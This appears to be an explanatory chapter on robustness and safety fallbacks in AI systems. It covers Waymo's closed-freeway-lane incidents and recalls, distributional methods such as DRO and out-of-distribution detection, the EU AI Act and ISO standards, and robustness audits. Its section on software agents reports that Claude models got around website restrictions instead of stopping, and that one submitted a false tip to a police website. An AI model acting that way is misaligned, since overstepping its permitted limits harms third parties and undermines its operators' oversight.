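Waymo began installing the update on 16 June. Freeway trips started to resume on 25 June, and every car capable of driverless operation had the new software by 29 June. The update improved the recognition of construction zones and gave them higher priority. As a fallback, it also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a construction zone.

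Waymo's November recall report lists eight further events with closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). On 6 November the company updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". A few days later, on 9 November according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), three cars entered freeway lanes that cones marked as closed.

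California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) described a similar event but dated it earlier. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes the department as saying that three Waymo cars entered a construction closure near Burlingame on 5 November. These cars may be among the eight earlier events, or one of the dates may be wrong. The date matters because an entry on 5 November is not evidence about an update made on 6 November. However, Waymo reported three entries after the update in its own filing, and it had little reason to invent them.

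Also on 6 November, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. It briefly drove onto the shoulder, according to Rivers. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways starting 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The department noted that the new incidents came after restrictions and corrective actions that had followed the events of 18 May (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). The ban will last until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. Waymo then restricted freeway operations in its other markets to "evaluate our performance" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

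Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes two recalls that Waymo filed on 19 November. Each appears to cover the company's entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo is still working on a remedy. The other concerns intersections where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily hid the officer from view. Waymo completed the update for this problem on 6 November.

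### Waymo's account and its safety record

Waymo attributes the closed-lane events to unusual circumstances and says they caused no collisions or injuries. It describes the two recalls as standard steps in refining its technology as it expands to more complex driving. It also reports that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers.

The DMV's concern can be justified even if the safety record is accurate. The record averages over all of Waymo's driverless driving, most of which involves no closed lanes, just as model A's average error depends mostly on day pictures. Road workers in a closed lane face the risk in that particular condition. Eleven entries without a collision are also limited evidence about that risk. If each entry independently had a 24% chance of ending in a collision, eleven in a row would still pass without one about 5%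 of the time.

The entries were probably not independent. The two recall reports list 24, at least 15 of which happened on just three days. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, whereas human drivers differ. But a fleet can share what one car reports, and could use the first entry to close the road on every other car's map.

### Foreseen but not solved

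An unforeseen input is one missing from the designers' analysis, and few of the situations behind Waymo's reported failures clearly fit that description. Road construction is common, and the company had certainly foreseen closed lanes by 20 April 2026, when its safety committee began to review the Phoenix events. The flood recall of May 2026 is an even clearer example of a foreseen situation. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road might detect a flooded lane that it could not cross and then slow down without stopping, which means the fallback was inadequate even though the detection worked.

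The police traffic break is harder to classify. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that officers weave slowly across all the lanes to create a gap in traffic, often so that someone can clear debris or an accident. Hogan had never heard of traffic breaks before moving to California, but stayed behind the police cars when first encountering one. California police know the practice, so designers could have foreseen it, but outsiders can't tell whether Waymo's did without seeing their hazard analysis.

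| Situation | Foreseen? | What went wrong | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded lane | Yes | Car might slow but not stop | Tighter weather limits and new maps as an interim remedy |
| Stopped school bus | Yes | Car drove on too early | Software update |
| Closed freeway lane | Yes | Car did not recognise the closure or gave it too little priority | Updates in June and November, then no driverless freeway trips |
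| Police traffic break | Unclear | Car tried to pass | No driverless freeway trips |
| Officer directing traffic | Yes, but perhaps not the loss of sight | Collision after the officer was hidden | Software update |

A software update does not always fix a foreseen problem. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into Waymo cars that had passed stopped school buses, and that most of the violations happened after the company said it had installed the fix.

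Waymo's withdrawal from freeways was a different kind of measure because it narrowed the operating domain. A car that never enters a freeway can't drive into a closed freeway lane, whether or not its software recognises cones. The interim flood remedy, which NHTSA acknowledged in a letter, worked partly in the same way, by adding weather limits. Leaving the freeways also reduced the service, since Waymo had offered freeway trips in five of its 15 metropolitan areas. The company is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so it can still collect data there.

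Keeping a self-driving car off highways doesn't remove the related problems on ordinary streets, which also have roadworks and police officers. This limit can also conflict with other rules. Hogan asks what the car should do if police direct it onto a highway.

### Software agents that meet an obstacle

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks by using software such as a browser or a code editor. It may run into obstacles such as missing files, refused permissions and websites that block automated visitors. Stopping is usually safer for an agent than for a car in traffic, although it may leave a task half done. A good fallback is to stop, report the obstacle and ask the user how to proceed.

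Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but Fortune (October 2026) reported that police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

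Developers can also narrow an agent's operating domain, as Waymo did when it took its cars off freeways. An agent without internet access can't submit a form on somebody else's website, however it reacts to an obstacle. This again reduces what the service can do, because the agent can't look anything up online either.

Reporting the obstacle matters even when the agent has done nothing improper. If a user asks for a summary of ten contracts and the agent covers only nine because a file was missing, the user can't correct the omission without knowing about it.

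Developers could instruct the agent to report missing files, but they would then rely on the same model to follow the instruction. An independent check could compare the files the user listed with those the agent opened. It would find the tenth contract missing whether or not the model mentioned it.

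## How distributional methods compare with the design recommendations

Although worst-case training comes from statistics and operations research and fallbacks come from safety engineering, someone designing a car on a fixed budget still has to choose between them. The table compares the main methods, and its last column shows which of Varshney's four strategies from engineering each method implements, if any.

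| Method | What designers must know about the shift | When it acts | Guarantee | Outside its assumptions | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRO | Which distributions may occur | In training | Lowest worst-case expected loss over those distributions | No useful limit on the error | Safety reserve |
| Invariant risk minimisation | That one relation stays fixed while misleading ones vary between training environments | In training | Use of the stable relation, proved only for linear settings | Model may rely on the misleading cue | Inherently safe design |
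| Importance weighting | That right answers stay the same and old data cover the new inputs | After new data arrive | Correct average estimate of the new error | Leaves out errors on inputs the old data lack | None |
| Test-time adaptation | That recent inputs resemble the next ones | During use | None | Model may do worse than before | None |
| OOD detection with reject option | How familiar inputs score | At each input | False alarm rate on familiar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs pass as familiar | Safe fail |
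| Simplex fallback | Largest disturbances and delays | In each control cycle | System stays in its recovery region | Switch comes too late | Safe fail |
| Operating limits | Where the system works | Before and during a trip | No exposure to excluded conditions that the system can recognise | System runs where nobody tested it | Inherently safe design |

Varshney and Alemzadeh list worst-case training under safety reserves and the reject option under safe fail. The other placements in the table are looser. Adaptation fits none of the four categories well, because it involves learning about the new conditions instead of limiting the harm they can do. The table omits procedural safeguards because they are things people do, such as audits.

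DRO builds a reserve against changes that designers have specified. Model B gives up 3 points of accuracy by day to gain 12 points at night, so the owner benefits only if more than 20% of pictures are taken at night. The reserve doesn't reduce availability, since B still answers on every picture, but someone had to anticipate night pictures. If designers instead let the adversary replace a tenth of the pictures with anything at all, every model would fail on that whole tenth in the worst case, so the allowance would provide no basis for preferring one model to another during training.

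Detection and fallback need less foresight. Engineers can set a detector's threshold using only familiar images, and a Simplex controller works whatever caused the bad command. These methods make the car less available, because it slows down or stops, often unnecessarily. Designers still need enough foresight to prepare a safe way to stop.

### Models A and B with a detector

Suppose 1% of pictures are unfamiliar and both models are wrong on half of them. The other 99% are 60% day and 40% night, a mix on which model A errs 9.2% of the time and model B 6.2%. The total errors are

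A: 0.99 × 9.2% + 0.01 × 50% = 9.6%,

B: 0.99 × 6.2% + 0.01 × 50% = 6.6%.

Moving from A to B removes 3 percentage points of error, all on familiar pictures. The 0.5 points from unfamiliar pictures remain.

Now add the detector from the earlier example, which catches 80% of unfamiliar inputs and raises a false alarm on 5% of familiar ones. It cuts the unfamiliar part from 0.5 points to 0.1. In exchange, the car stops on

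0.01 × 80% + 0.99 × 5% = 5.75% of pictures.

The false alarms also remove a few ordinary mistakes, because the car does not act on the model's answer when it stops. Per 10,000 pictures, the four possible designs give:

| Design | Errors on familiar pictures | Errors on unfamiliar pictures | Total errors | Stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 911 | 50 | 961 | 0 |
| B | 614 | 50 | 664 | 0 |
| A with detector | 865 | 10 | 875 | 575 |
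| B with detector | 583 | 10 | 593 | 575 |

With these numbers, choosing B prevents far more errors than adding the detector. This result depends on the low share of unfamiliar pictures and on counting every error as equally harmful. It also assumes that false alarms are unrelated to the model's mistakes, that the detector performs as well on these unfamiliar pictures as on those in its tests, and that a stop does no harm.

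The last assumption is the weakest, since another vehicle can hit a stopped car. With model B, the detector prevents 71 errors and causes 575 stops, so it does more harm than good if an average stop is more than about 12% as harmful as an average error. For model A the break-even point is about 15%, because A makes more errors for the detector to prevent. Slowing down instead of stopping would make each alarm less harmful. If a tenth of all pictures were unfamiliar, the detector would still be worthwhile with B even with stops a third as harmful as errors.

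### Does work on model robustness distract from safety?

Kästner argues in *Safety* that industry, government and academic projects often discuss model robustness as a safety strategy without considering anything broader. A more robust model makes fewer mistakes, but each remaining mistake can do as much harm as before. Kästner would treat every model as an unreliable component and put hazard analysis and mitigation first. He also suggests borrowing from chaos engineering, in which engineers deliberately cause faults in a running system. They would occasionally inject wrong predictions so that nobody could design the rest of the system assuming the model is right. On a test track, for example, engineers could give model A's car a "clear road" prediction in front of a foam obstacle, and the radar would have to trigger the brakes.

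Some arithmetic supports Kästner. If a guardrail such as the radar catches 90% of the model's errors, it misses 96 of model A's 961 errors and 66 of model B's 664. Keeping model A and improving the guardrail to catch 95% would leave only 48 uncaught. A team that spends its whole budget on the model may therefore miss the better investment.

The reply is that guardrails and fallbacks have the same weakness as the model they protect against. Many depend on models of their own, and on thresholds that can go wrong when conditions shift. Suppose the detector raises false alarms on 4% of day pictures and 24% of night pictures. On the original mix of 95% day and 5% night, the average is 5%, as the engineers intended. When the owner starts working late shifts, the average rises to 12%, and the car stops on more than twice as many pictures as planned, even though both kinds of picture are familiar.

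Varshney and Alemzadeh warn that a fallback triggered by low model confidence is also unreliable where training data are sparse. The hazard analysis behind a fallback may have missed the hazard the system encounters.

Kästner gives robustness a supporting role. A system can check during use whether slightly altered versions of a picture receive the same label, and switch to a fallback if they do not. But rigorous checks often take as much computation as several thousand model predictions. At 3,000 per picture, a camera that takes ten pictures a second would need the computation of 30,000 predictions every second.

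Kästner bases his complaint about neglect on experience, not a count of projects, so the extent of the neglect is hard to judge. His order of priorities is right where a safeguard can work without the model, as a pressure sensor in a train door does, but less convincing where only a model can recognise the danger. A Waymo car that does not recognise cones across a freeway lane has nothing to trigger its fallback, so improving recognition is safety work. The flood recall supports his priorities, since the car could detect the water and still fail to stop.

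### What the EU AI Act requires, and from when

Article 15 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, sets robustness duties for high-risk systems, including those that sort job applications or serve as safety components in certain products. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must reach an appropriate level of robustness and perform consistently throughout their lives. They must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system and its surroundings. Providers may achieve robustness through redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning after its release, providers must also limit the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later decisions.

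The Act therefore uses "robustness" for measures that Kästner would call safety mechanisms. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a paper on how the law fits software agents, finds this approach too narrow because it treats robustness mainly as resilience to technical faults. Its counterexample is German petrol stations' pricing software, which colluded to raise margins at drivers' expense. A backup copy of the same software would presumably not have prevented the collusion.

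Article 15 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), dated 8 July, postponed it. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Lawmakers said they postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time.

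Systems already on the market before those dates need to comply only if their design changes significantly, and the exemption extends to later units of the same type and model. Distribution shift can happen without a design change, so a recruitment model from 2026 could get worse as applicants change and remain exempt. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030.

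Article 15 would not apply directly to Model A's car, because motor vehicles are in Section B of Annex I and products in that section are exempt from most of the Act. The European Union moved machinery to Section B in the same amendment. Requirements like those in Article 15 reach these products through the rules for each sector.

Providers also lack an official standard for robustness. A system that conforms to a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the corresponding duty. As of October 2026, only the standard on quality management had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date. Work on the robustness standard began only on 4 August 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN.

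### What a provider could show

Until the standard arrives, Spain's AI agency offers a non-binding guide, AESIA (2025). One of its examples is a system meant to detect false reports. The provider takes a sample of reports, replaces 5% of the words in each at random, and checks that the classifications hardly change. The guide warns that this test gives guarantees only for the reports tested, though more extensive testing can reduce the problem.

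In another example, a system that evaluates employees for promotion may lack information about some of them. The causes are too varied to list, so the system checks how much information it has on each employee and alerts staff to everyone with less than average. This method can catch a gap that nobody foresaw. AESIA also recommends that a system shut down automatically if it raises an alarm about its robustness and nobody responds within a safe time.

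*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) matches Article 15 with tests that an assessor could look for, including stress tests on extreme loads and unusual cases, drift detection, and controlled faults. For a model trained with DRO, the evidence could also include its error in each stated condition, measured on pictures it had not trained on, but the use of DRO would not be evidence by itself.

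The conditions have to be specific. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) criticises goals such as "robust to dissimilar inputs", because a model may do well across several distributions within one field and fail completely outside it. Recital 75 of the Act, an explanatory passage, mentions "unexpected situations", while the duty to manage risks in Article 9 concerns foreseeable risks. A provider can test for foreseeable risks, but for the rest, a detector and a safe shutdown are more plausible evidence than any test score.

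Companies that build on somebody else's model may also lack the technical information they need to demonstrate compliance. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes work with a bank on a system that uses an outside language model to read and rank job applications. The company that provides the finished system is responsible for compliance, but without knowing what the model was trained on, for instance, it can hardly determine which applications differ from the training data.

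### Hazards without a fault

Carmakers use other standards. The older ISO 26262 covers hazards from faulty electronics. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, either because a function is not good enough for the situation or because people misuse it in foreseeable ways. Model A's 20% error at night clearly falls under ISO 21448, since the camera and software both work as built.

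ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Its aim is to make both known and unknown hazardous scenarios rare enough that the remaining risk is acceptable. For known hazardous scenarios, such as driving at night, DRO could supply a better model, and operating limits could remove the scenario. Tests would then have to show that the measure used works.

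Finding unknown scenarios requires exploration, such as long test drives. If a car covers a million kilometres without a new kind of hazardous event, the true rate of such events is below about 3 per million kilometres with 95% confidence. This calculation assumes that future driving resembles the test driving, so a bound from summer tests would not apply to driving in snow, however many kilometres the car covered.

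ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies the ideas of both standards to AI components in road vehicles. It calls for a reasoned argument that the component is safe enough, supported by evidence about its data, development, testing and monitoring in use. This evidence could include records of which conditions the training images cover, errors by condition, a detector's measured miss rate, and tests of the fallback. Neither document requires a particular training method. *Safety* notes that most existing safety standards, among which it lists ISO 21448, predate the wide use of machine learning, a gap that ISO/PAS 8800 addresses.

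### Auditing a robustness claim

An audit is a procedural safeguard that begins with a testable claim. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) defines a robustness claim as one that names the system, the behaviour it will maintain, the conditions, and the criterion for acceptance. For example, "Model B errs on at most 10% of pictures from lit city streets at night" qualifies, but "Model B is robust at night" is too vague. If Model B makes 80 errors on 1,000 such pictures, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate reaches up to about 9.8%, so the claim just passes. With the same error rate on only 200 pictures, the interval would extend above 10%, and the result would be too uncertain to support the claim.

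Owotogbe and colleagues stress that evidence about one kind of change does not establish robustness to another, and that it can go out of date as data, models or conditions change. Auditors' access also limits what they can check. An auditor who can only send pictures to model B can measure its errors, but needs the training records to find out that the training data has no winter pictures.

Researchers drew 43 requirements for an audit framework from 74 studies and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. The practitioners agreed or strongly agreed in 81% of the ratings, and their comments led to a 44th requirement, on components and suppliers outside the company's control. The survey measured whether practitioners found the requirements relevant and practical. Nobody has yet evaluated the requirements in real audits, so it is unknown whether they would expose a weak claim.

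Mukundan and colleagues also specify what should happen when a claim fails. In their proposed "Validity Case", an institution states the claim behind a decision, the evidence for it and the limits of its use. If the evidence falls short, the institution must narrow the use, gather more evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider past decisions. For a carmaker whose claim about night driving failed, the equivalent would be to keep the car off the road after dark.

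The table shows what each family of methods could contribute as evidence.

| Document | DRO and invariant training | Detection | Fallback and operating limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 15 | Stable error across stated conditions | Drift monitoring and alarms outside the intended domain | Tested backup and fail-safe plans |
| ISO 21448 | Lower error in known hazardous scenarios | Measured ability to notice the edge of the operating domain | Removal of hazardous scenarios, or less harm from them |
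| ISO/PAS 8800 | Data coverage and test results for the AI component | Results of monitoring in use | Evidence that the vehicle tolerates the component's errors |
| Robustness audit | Error within the claimed limit | Misses and false alarms within claimed limits | Safe response to injected faults |

Model A's manufacturer could not support any claim about the camera's accuracy in snow, because it has no pictures of snow. It could support a claim about the car, such as that the car stops within 50 metres on a dry road whenever the radar detects an object and the camera reports none. An auditor could test this claim by feeding the car false "clear road" labels, without knowing what might cause the camera to produce them.
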